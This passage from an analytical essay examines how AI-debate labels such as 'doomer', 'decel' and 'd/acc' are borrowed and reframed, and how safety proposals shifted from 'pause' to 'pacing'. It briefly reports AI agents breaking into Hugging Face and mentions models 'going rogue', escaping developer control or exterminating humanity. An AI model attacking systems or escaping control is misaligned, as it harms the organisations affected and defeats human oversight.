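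The same AFP article put "cult" in quotation marks, treating it as an accelerationist allegation, but treated "doomer" as an ordinary name, though both words came to the AI debate largely through critics. It also reported that accelerationists "accuse doomers" of being a front for companies that want to crush their rivals, wording that tells readers the accusation is disputed but doesn't tell them the name is disputed too.

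In Marketplace's report on the picnic, the reporter wrote that people sometimes call this crowd doomers and that "it's usually not a compliment". Within a few sentences she used the word herself, ending with the remark that "even doomers" like to go to a picnic.

There is more evidence that the word "doomer" has spread than that it has become less insulting. The picnic took place in the autumn of 2026, and the reporter still thought her listeners should know that the word was usually unkind. "Calling them doomers" also comes first in Johnston's list of what critics did to safety advocates after Coxon resigned, which suggests that people trying to damage someone's reputation still expected the insult to work.

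Journalists have not accepted a positive meaning either, which Popa-Wyatt's third level requires. They use "doomer" because it is short and readers know it. Such use may eventually make the word inoffensive to the people it describes, as happened with "Quaker" and "Tory", which both began as insults. But that took generations, and the US Defense Department was posting "No dooming" in the same month that AFP's heading appeared.

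### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who had made a large cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, borrowed from the accelerationists in a different way. On 27 November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, an answer to the manifesto Andreessen had published the month before.

Vitalik Buterin agreed with much of Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He thought technology had huge benefits and that the costs of even a ten-year delay were "incredibly high". But he argued that direction matters as well as speed, and that pursuing profit isn't enough to get the direction right. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol. He described opponents of technology as seeing safety behind them and dystopia ahead, and accelerationists as seeing danger behind and utopia ahead. He himself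 saw danger behind humanity and several paths ahead, some of them bad.

Buterin worried about AI more than other inventions because he saw it as a new type of mind that might overtake humans and, if it turned against them, leave no survivors. He proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up protective technologies, such as computer security and defences against disease, so that they stay ahead of dangerous ones. The "d" could stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication. Buterin complained that both sides of the AI debate had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

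The "/acc" suffix helped Buterin address people who would have ignored an essay in favour of AI safety. He thanked readers from both camps for their comments on the essay, including Nate Soares and Sriram Krishnan, who was then a partner at Andreessen's firm. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety recommended the essay as more nuanced than Andreessen's manifesto or e/acc. A year later, Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers, held a one-day summit on d/acc, and Buterin joined the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

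By then the name covered policies that few accelerationists would recognise as acceleration. In January 2025 Buterin proposed legal liability for people who develop, deploy or use AI. He also proposed a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware, which could cut available computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025). If used, this pause would affect far more of the world's computing than the one proposed in the 2023 pause letter.

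Supporters of e/acc were themselves spreading the suffix when Buterin borrowed it. Studio Dirt counted at least seven offshoots of the e/acc label and quoted a Twitter user who called such tags "pronouns for tech people", so another letter in front of "/acc" looked normal. But anyone who argues under that name accepts that acceleration is good and that the only question is what to accelerate. Buterin believes that about most technology, but the name would be a poor fit for a safety advocate who mainly wants AI companies to stop.

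### The "decel president"

404 Media used "decel" against the people who had popularized it, writing that technology companies had backed Trump to get acceleration and "got a decel president instead". The article referred to Andreessen's manifesto, which had named Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. The outlet wrote in the subheading that effective accelerationists had "methodically" blown off each toe, rather than shooting themselves in the foot by accident.

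In 2023, a writer for the same site had expected to be called a "decel", so here a target of the insult was using it against the other side. The insult works because "decel" can describe a policy's effect, whatever the policy's author says he wants. A president who rejects every safeguard on AI can still slow it down, for instance by making imported equipment more expensive or keeping out foreign engineers.

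The joke is that accelerationists fail to meet their own standard, that slowing technology is shameful. Someone who likes technology and dislikes Trump can make the joke sincerely. Yudkowsky could hardly do so, because he wants governments to slow AI and would have to praise a president who did. That may be why the best-known reversal of "decel" came from a news site rather than a safety organisation.

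### Who has captured the government

Safety advocates can use the charge of "regulatory capture" more comfortably, because they do object to companies controlling their regulators. They reverse Andreessen and Sacks's version, saying that investors and AI companies have won over the government to avoid rules. Both camps took the phrase from economics.

Johnston made a version of this argument in September 2026. Critics of AI safety had told people to follow the money and dismissed warnings about AI as a "psyop", a covert operation to manipulate opinion. He replied that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He was also answering the "industrial complex" charge, but he did not adopt Sacks's phrase.

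The reversed charge of capture has some support. AFP reported that Andreessen and Sacks have considerable influence in the White House, and Sacks went from investing in technology to advising the president on it. But their influence doesn't prove capture. Sacks opposed regulation before he took office, so nobody needed to pay him to hold that view, and Trump may have chosen him because they already agreed. Safety advocates rightly make the same argument about effective altruist grants.

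The stronger complaint is about the appointment itself. When a government asks an investor in an industry to set policy for that industry, it makes regulatory capture easy, even if the investor is honest. Staffing a safety regulator entirely with former Anthropic employees would do the same.

### What accelerationists and companies took

Accelerationists have also borrowed from their opponents, as with the mocking "effective" in e/acc's name. Critics who said "doomer" were borrowing too, since safety advocates already used the word "doom". When Shapira put "doom" in the title of his show, he was reclaiming a word that safety advocates had never entirely stopped using.

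The term "p(doom)" has spread further than "doomer" and caused less resentment. When Shapira appeared on Steve Bannon's War Room in January 2026, the host Joe Allen asked for his p(doom) about four minutes into the programme, according to the timings in *Doom Debates*. Marketplace explained the term to a general audience as "the probability that AI kills us all", which is narrower than the usual meaning. Anyone who gives a p(doom), even an accelerationist who says "zero", has accepted part of the safety advocates' frame, because they have agreed that one can sensibly give odds on extinction.

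AI companies have been the most successful at adopting the word "safety". AFP described Google, Microsoft and Amazon as veterans of talking about safety while keeping regulation to a minimum, and said that OpenAI speaks about the dangers "while still accelerating". A company can be sincere about safety and still oppose a law. But when every company claims the word, the public can no longer use it to identify who wants restraint, which is partly why Yudkowsky looked for a replacement. The MisAnthropic Statement tried to reclaim the word by declaring that Anthropic is not "a safe AI company".

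### How far anyone can count

By a loose count, safety advocates have borrowed three things from the other side, namely "doomer" as a name for themselves, the "/acc" suffix and the charge of regulatory capture. Accelerationists have borrowed two. They took "effective" for their own name, and Guillaume Verdon endorsed the safety advocates' standard when he signed the MisAnthropic Statement. 404 Media's "decel president" joke counts for neither side because it came from a news site.

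That three-to-two lead is fragile. Buterin has said he sympathises with much of e/acc, so one could call him a moderate accelerationist who renamed his own camp. Without his case and the phrase that came from economists, safety advocates have one borrowing and accelerationists have two. The companies' use of "safety" would widen that gap only if OpenAI and Google count as accelerationists, and AFP placed them in a cautious middle.

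Safety advocates also had more terms to adopt, because their opponents gave them several nicknames. E/acc chose its own name and had no insult to reclaim. The main word safety advocates use against AI companies is "reckless", which few executives would want to call themselves.

Nobody knows how often either side uses the other's terms. Johnston's analysis doesn't show this, because he sorted posts by line of attack, not by who first used a word. This section counts Shapira and Buterin as one borrowing each, although Shapira calls himself a "doomer" week after week and Buterin coined "d/acc" only once.

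## How well the labels fit, and what they do to audiences

Plenty of people in the debate fit neither side, although any count of which side borrowed more words from the other assumes that there are two. Michael Vassar, a former president of the organisation that became MIRI, puts his p(doom) in the tens of percents by 2050, so he is a doomer by most definitions. Yet Shapira, in *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*, introduces him as someone who thinks the people trying to pause AI are "bad people".

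Those who do want a pause disagree about who should stop first. Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but wrote an essay against what he named SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the demand that worried companies, employees and countries stop even if their rivals carry on. He fears that stopping unilaterally would hurt humanity's chances if a worldwide pause never comes. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, though he thought his practical differences with Alexander were smaller than they looked. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Shapira that nobody can work at Anthropic and be serious about safety.

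An accelerationist who called all four of them doomers would be right about their fears, but his listeners would learn very little about what the four want done.

### More than two positions

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argued against sorting people into two groups, "Ethics", researchers who study harms such as bias and inequality, and "Alignment", people who fear AI that nobody can control. The two groups had clashed over the 2023 pause letter. An earlier version of the paper, *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), described a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between them. Accelerationists belong to neither group, so the paper is only indirect evidence about the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist".

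Bristow and his colleagues found that both groups think technology companies don't take responsibility seriously, and that both support many of the same rules. They differ most on how likely AI is to escape human control. They also tend to have different values. Alignment tries to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while Ethics gives priority to people who are already badly off.

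The paper lists nine further questions that divide people who work on AI, such as whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether open models are dangerous and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. Yes-or-no answers to these questions could combine in 512 ways, but in practice people's answers are correlated, so two labels might fit most people fairly well. A closer fit would worry Bristow and colleagues more. When people's opinions on separate questions line up with their group, political scientists call it "ideological sorting" and regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict. People whose opinions don't line up this way can act as "surprising validators", who make one group's views understandable to the other. Vitalik Buterin, who likes technology and fears superintelligent AI, is a good example.

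*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three positions, using one text for each: MIRI's "The Problem", Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Extinction, if AI pursues goals of its own | Abundance through growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
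| Who should lead | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities that technology affects |
| Science and technology | Promising, but AI could take them out of human hands | The solution to every material problem | Political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
| What will happen otherwise | Catastrophe, unless governments stop it | Stagnation, if governments interfere | Deeper inequality, unless communities resist |

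Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three texts are deterministic, in that each treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That is a strange use of the word. A doctor who tells a patient that he will die without an operation isn't a determinist, because she is asking him to make a choice. Almost any manifesto pairs a warning with a remedy in this way. Manifestos are also starker than the views of most people who agree with them, so comparing three of them will make the positions look further apart than they are.

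Some of DAIR's allies would group the camps differently again. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay from the autumn of 2026, argued that "boosters" and doomers are closer than people suppose, since both proclaim how powerful the technology is. It quoted Emily Bender's complaint that journalists believe industry insiders of either kind and put critics in a "sceptics box". On this view, Yudkowsky belongs with Verdon because both expect superintelligence, though he belongs with Gebru on whether governments should restrain AI companies.

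### What the arguments about extinction disagree on

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined arguments made on the Lex Fridman Podcast to look for the source of the disagreement. Their sample was 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, of the interview show, which has many guests from AI research and business. Language models summarised each guest's statements about the risks and effects of AI and broke them down into conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled each premise as a present or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also supplied unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed.

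Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, which made 9,222 pairs, and dropped the 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs (82%) as real contradictions, meaning that nobody could hold both conclusions at once.

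For each contradictory pair, the models then searched the two arguments for incompatible claims. They separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear once the speakers settled a root disagreement.

One pair set Yann LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun thinks people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The models found three root disagreements:

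- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the historical pattern, in which people invent countermeasures to each new technology, applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance

Four other disagreements followed from the first. Across all the pairs, the results were as follows:

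| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements concerned what AI will do and what would cause it to do that. Factual claims were the most common kind of premise, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the root disagreements. Values accounted for about a ninth, and definitions for the small remainder. In arguments about jobs, forecasts alone made up nearly half of the root disagreements. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, though there were too few of these arguments to rule out chance.

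The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. For example, the models classified the third disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy as factual, but whether an old pattern will hold in a new kind of disaster sounds more like a forecast. Value disagreements are easier to distinguish from the rest, but across all topics speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers fully accepted 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, but they were checking how well the models extracted the arguments, not how well the models classified the disagreements. The best support comes from an earlier project in which opposing experts argued with each other for months and hardly converged. It also found that they differed mainly over forecasts and causes.

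The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all 9,182 pairs come from 193 conclusions, and a single optimistic conclusion could appear in as many as 106 pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error, and the main results held. But the guests of one podcast aren't typical of everyone who argues about AI. Values would also probably matter more in an argument about whether to pause AI development than in one about whether extinction is likely.

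### Temperament, motive and the way people talk

Calling people "doomers" or accusing them of seeking regulatory capture attributes their forecasts to temperament or business interests. Koçak and her colleagues can't refute either explanation, since they studied the reasons people gave in public and made no claim about their motives. Being cheerful or owning shares in an AI company may make it easier to believe that AI will improve gradually.

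The study found that, within a topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. This counts against the popular picture of sober optimists who rely on evidence and doomers who rely on feeling. Pessimists gave slightly more premises for each conclusion, 5.85 on average against 5.47 for optimists. The extra premises don't make their arguments better, and the researchers suggested that pessimists may have felt they had more explaining to do. Someone who attributes fear of AI to temperament needs other evidence, such as evidence that people who fear AI are also unusually gloomy about other technologies, and many of them are not.

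If the disagreement is mostly about causes and forecasts, research and events can narrow it more easily than they could a dispute over values. But a label gives people a reason not to try to narrow it. Someone who has decided that Yampolskiy is a doomer can dismiss him without asking whether failures would be recoverable. Koçak and her colleagues worry that disagreements like this will become conflicts of identity.

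The two labels may describe how people talk about AI better than what they think about it. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 44 AI professionals, 13 of them twice, in 2021 and 2023, and analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets. They identified three debates: how to build AI, whether it is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. When the professionals discussed moral questions, they tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, but not both.

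Even so, colleagues could easily have labeled one of them, whom the researchers call Raymond, either an accelerationist or a doomer, depending on which of his remarks they heard. He said that AI might pull humanity out of its "current downward spiral", but he also thought it foolish to build something smarter and more powerful than people and then try to enslave it.

### Pinker, Alexander and the line between safety and doom

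In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued in public about whether AI could wipe out humanity and how to describe the people who think it might. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) had already quoted Pinker as saying that these people shared a "bad epistemic habit" of adding one dubious assumption to another.

In September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter in the magazine Quillette. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, he said that he took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He wanted to deal with them through careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He thought doomsday scenarios didn't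 help and were based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. He admitted that he had underestimated language models and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly.

Alexander replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable". He had accused Pinker of personal attacks, and Pinker said he had mostly offered reasonable arguments, which Alexander then answered. Pinker had objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander said GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and later models will be more intelligent still. He compared intelligence to size, saying it may be unclear whether a tall, thin man is bigger than a short, fat one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both. He also pointed out that in 2022 and 2023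 Pinker had doubted that language models would improve much.

Alexander makes the stronger case, at least about whether AI will keep improving. But a more intelligent machine might still have no wish to dominate anyone. That is Pinker's other objection, and it needs a separate answer.

In November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, promised in his subtitle to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". He opened with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and noted that Alexander, a co-author, has put the probability of extinction at between one in five and one in three. That fairly summarizes an alarming view, but Pinker was less fair about dates. He wrote that 2027, then six weeks away, was the authors' "modal (most likely) year", but they meant the most likely year for someone to build human-level AI. The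 passage he quoted puts the killing in mid-2030. A reader could conclude that Alexander expected everyone to die within about a year.

The distinction between safety and doom is useful if "doom" means telling people that nothing can help. Alexander doesn't tell people that, since he wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. His forecast would place him under "doom" and much of what he recommends under "safety". Pinker's own list of serious risks includes poorly constrained AI agents, and many doomsday scenarios begin with such agents.

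Pinker and Alexander differ on how much damage such agents could do, and whether people would get another chance. LeCun and Yampolskiy have a similar disagreement. Engineers have made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes. If people can recover from AI failures, they can learn from them in the same way, and Pinker's programme may be enough. If the first serious failure could also be the last, someone has to slow down before it happens. Calling one answer "safety" and the other "doom" makes the first sound sensible before anyone has argued for it.

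Pinker could still be useful to safety advocates, because a reader who would ignore Yudkowsky might listen when a well-known sceptic asks for independent oversight of AI companies.

### What happens to a warning

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people who hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" may remember only "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors and so speeds up AI. Their best-known example is Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, but if he meant it, Yudkowsky, the most famous doomer, helped to create one of the companies he most wants to stop.

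Strong language can also put people off. Another interviewee said that when he hears "catastrophic" or similar big words, "I switch off completely". These are two anecdotes, and the researchers say they did not measure how frames affect what people do. But the anecdotes show that the same warning could attract one listener and lose another, so a campaigner can't judge its effect from her own supporters.

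Critics such as Gebru worry instead that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Anthis and his colleagues cite two recent empirical studies to argue that concern about one risk doesn't reduce concern about others and may even increase it. This is plausible, since someone who distrusts AI companies over extinction risk may also distrust them over biased hiring software.

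Evidence that readers still care about bias after reading about extinction would address only part of the critics' complaint, which is about money and political attention as well as individual worry. A person can worry about both problems at once, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both, and a senator with time for only one AI hearing has to choose between extinction and hiring software.

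### Whether hostile labels make people less worried

The polls of 2026 show no sign that people became less concerned about AI as hostile labels spread, which is the effect the labels' users hope for. The Defense Department and the New York Post attacked effective altruists in September, around the time that AI was, according to David Shor, rapidly becoming more important to voters. In the Politico poll cited that month, most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

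This doesn't prove that the labels failed. Coxon's resignation probably caused both the attacks and the attention, and the public might have become even more worried if nobody had attacked him or his allies. Also, voters who think AI is important don't necessarily agree with safety advocates about it.

A national average could also hide a real effect. Mowshowitz, a safety advocate, wrote in thezvi's *AI #189* in October that opponents were attacking anyone associated with AI safety in order to create "negative polarization", which means getting people to reject a view because they dislike those who hold it. He can't know what his opponents intended, but the effect he describes would be measurable. Suppose that 60% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats are worried about AI. If officials persuade Republicans that their enemies are the ones who worry about it, the figures might become 50% and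 70%. With equal numbers in each party, the average would still be 60%. To detect the change, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after the attacks and report the answers by party.

Polls can't isolate the effect of a single word. Neither Anthis and his colleagues nor Koçak and her colleagues tested how "doomer" or "accelerationist" affects readers. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would show everyone the same short forecast, such as a 10% chance of human extinction from AI by 2040, but tell some readers that it came from an "AI doomer", others that it came from an "AI safety researcher", and the rest only the author's name. They would then ask how credible the author was and how likely extinction seemed. The answers would show whether "doomer" makes the author less credible without making extinction seem less likely. The researchers should run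 the same test with an argument for building AI faster, attributed to an "accelerationist", a "reckless tech executive" or a person with no label.

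## Whether safety claims were reframed under attack

Hostile labels may also change the people they are aimed at. A safety advocate tired of being called a "doomer" might start to warn of cyberattacks instead of extinction, even if the insult never drove away any of her readers. Between 2023 and 2026, the best-known demands for caution did seem to grow milder. Calls for a "pause" became calls for "pacing", a California bill that would have held developers responsible for disasters gave way to a law that requires them to publish documents, and some people who feared extinction talked more about national security.

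It is tempting to credit the attacks with all of this, but critics have attacked safety advocates almost continuously since 2023, so any later change came after an attack of some kind. An attack forced a change only if three conditions hold:

- The wording or content of the claim changed after the attack.
- The speakers themselves gave the attack as a reason.
- Rival causes, such as new evidence, a veto, a change of government or a new audience, don't explain the change as well.

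The test is strict because it requires an admission, and people who give in to ridicule rarely admit it. Attacks may still have influenced a claim that fails the test, but nobody has shown that they did.

### From "pause" to "pace"

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked them to make the stop "public and verifiable" and to use the time to write shared rules that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm.

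In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a much shorter letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduced it when it had 1,224 signatures. The employees wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Their only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing such work. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for an immediate slowdown.

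| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | The US government, with other countries | Companies, then democratic governments, then authoritarian ones too |
| What they should do | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Develop the means to slow automated AI development | Improve models more slowly, without halting training |
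| When | Immediately | Prepare now, slow down if it proves necessary | Now |
| For how long | At least six months | Unspecified | Unspecified, though "even an extra year or two" would help |
| Who would check | Independent outside experts | Unspecified | Outside evaluators working inside each company |

The employees asked for the least. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they didn't call for a stop or a pause. Amodei's proposal is harder to rank, because "pacing" sounds milder than "pausing" but could cause a longer delay. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous systems are two years away at the present speed. A six-month pause would delay them by six months. If companies instead worked at two thirds of their present speed, the systems would take three years to arrive, a delay of one year. At half speed they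 would take four years, a delay of two.

Different people wrote the three texts, so the change from "pause" to "pace" does not show that one group retreated. Amodei never favoured the 2023 pause. He wrote that it "made little sense" at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has since moved towards restraint, and his stated reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He mentioned the attacks on his company only to say that it had kept warning people "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

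The employees' choice of words is better evidence for the theory of a forced retreat. Mowshowitz thought one of the letter's key choices was to say "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", words that opponents had mocked for three years. But he explained the choice as a way to attract signatures, since people could sign if they wanted governments to prepare, even if they thought it was too early to slow down or disagreed about how bad the danger was. One OpenAI signatory, who has many accelerationist followers, assured them that he would "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Another OpenAI signatory thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban. The first would probably not have signed a letter that said "pause".

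Fortune (2026) suggested another reason for the careful language. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. Employees of both companies had good reason to be polite to the government, regardless of the attacks on them on X.

Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling". Its first sentence says that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He pointed out that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commute. This is a good criticism, but it doesn't show that an attack produced the wording, because Soares regarded hedges such as "may need" as concessions usually needed to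 get signatures.

The change from "pause" to "pace" therefore fails the test. The speakers gave other reasons for it, and the need to recruit people who build AI for a living explains it better. Those people also objected on practical grounds to stopping alone. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under conditions each could verify. A month later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem. The Future of Life Institute had said in 2023 that companies might privately want a pause but feel unable to take one, so the two letters agree on this point.

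In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He has left unclear whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country, and Mowshowitz asked him to say so in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such a pause would remove the objection about authoritarian states, so his answer would show how much weight he puts on the other two reasons.

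### From liability to disclosure in California

California's legislators changed both the content and the wording of their proposals. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Wiener also wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed a year later.

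| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Before release | Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Publish a report on the model and its risks |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No such duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
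| Largest penalty | For a first violation that leads to harm, 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million per violation |

If a company had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that led to harm. Under SB 53, the company would risk $1 million. Wiener weakened the remedy, in Benford and Snow's terms, but his diagnosis of the danger was much the same in both bills. SB 53 still covers risks of mass death, and it explicitly includes a model that escapes its developer's control.

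In August 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the legislature, its sponsor, Scott Wiener, dropped the proposed regulator, replaced a promise of "reasonable assurance" with the weaker "reasonable care", and stopped the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred or was threatened. He said he was responding to criticism from Anthropic and others in the industry. These amendments count as reframing under attack, because they followed the criticism, Wiener gave it as his reason, and nothing else that month explains them as well. But he was answering detailed objections to the bill's text, and nobody has shown that he gave up any part of it because someone called him a doomer.

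The larger change came after the veto. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach, and their report in June 2025 favoured disclosure. Wiener added publication requirements to SB 53 the following month and credited the report. After the veto, he had an obvious reason to write a bill Newsom would sign, so the veto explains this change better than the attacks do. The attacks may have helped to cause the veto, however. Days before it, Newsom publicly worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, one of the opponents' main arguments. But his complaint about smaller models was not one of theirs.

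Safety advocates went on to ask for more, which suggests that ridicule hadn't intimidated them. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei still considered transparency laws the right place to start. By June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In November he proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, set "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and regulate the pace of development. He also said that complying with the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to go further.

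Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had produced one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate one "for real". A company that complies with a transparency law this way may tell the public less than legislators hoped.

### From extinction to security and children

The best evidence that a backlash changed how advocates talk is Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His first advice on discussing AI risk was "Avoid doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, treating AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He wrote that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He said they had used the language of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable, and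 by 2025 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than in its risks.

He then asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world, with a population of 50 million, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He listed what the adviser should fear, including that the country might be hostile, that terrorists might borrow its skills and that a dictator might control it. He suggested that a competent official might call this the worst national security threat in a century. Quartz said the essay read like both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement".

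Unlike most speakers, Amodei gave the backlash as a reason when he urged others to adopt a sober tone. It is less clear that he changed his own. In a footnote he said that Anthropic had argued for the same cautious, evidence-based approach when AI risk was politically popular and when it was not. He is not a neutral judge of that, but the record partly supports him, because in July 2023 he told a Senate committee that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. He also continued to discuss extinction. The same essay considers an AI that decides to exterminate humanity because humans eat animals, or because it has concluded that it is playing a video game.

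Events explain the growing talk of cyberattacks better than a wish to avoid the doomer label does. In remarks recorded by the programmer Simon Willison, Amodei was still stressing cyberattacks and biological attacks in July 2026, the month AI agents broke into Hugging Face. People who mention cyberattacks after one has happened aren't necessarily using the word as a euphemism for extinction. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called such incidents a "warning shot". They warned of danger to digital infrastructure and essential systems if researchers couldn't stop models from "going rogue", a phrase they would have cut if they had been anxious to avoid the doomer label.

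Governments made similar name changes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart dropped the word "safety" from its name that June, though the change of administration is enough to explain the American decision.

The Future of Life Institute has also taken up children and families. In March 2026 it began working with Florida's state agencies, at the direction of Governor Ron DeSantis, on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The most likely reason is that it wanted to reach a new audience. A Republican governor can campaign more easily against a chatbot that harms a teenager than against superintelligence. Similarly, Bannon and Sanders shared a platform in September at what Texas Public Radio called the Pro-Human Assembly, a name that suits religious conservatives and trade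 unionists as well as people who fear extinction. The organisers did not say in either case that they were trying to escape an insult.

The institute did change its wording much earlier in response to an attack, within days of the pause letter. Critics such as Gebru had complained that the letter ignored harms that AI was already causing. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms and answered, "Absolutely not." It then listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage, several of which the letter hadn't mentioned. The institute itself gave the criticism as its reason, saying it would keep updating the page in response to questions and discussion in the media, and nothing else that week explains the page as well.

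This case meets all three conditions, although the change was small. The institute explained its position more fully but kept asking for the same pause. The attack came from people who worry about biased software, long before "doomer" and "decel" were common in newspapers.

### Claims that did not soften

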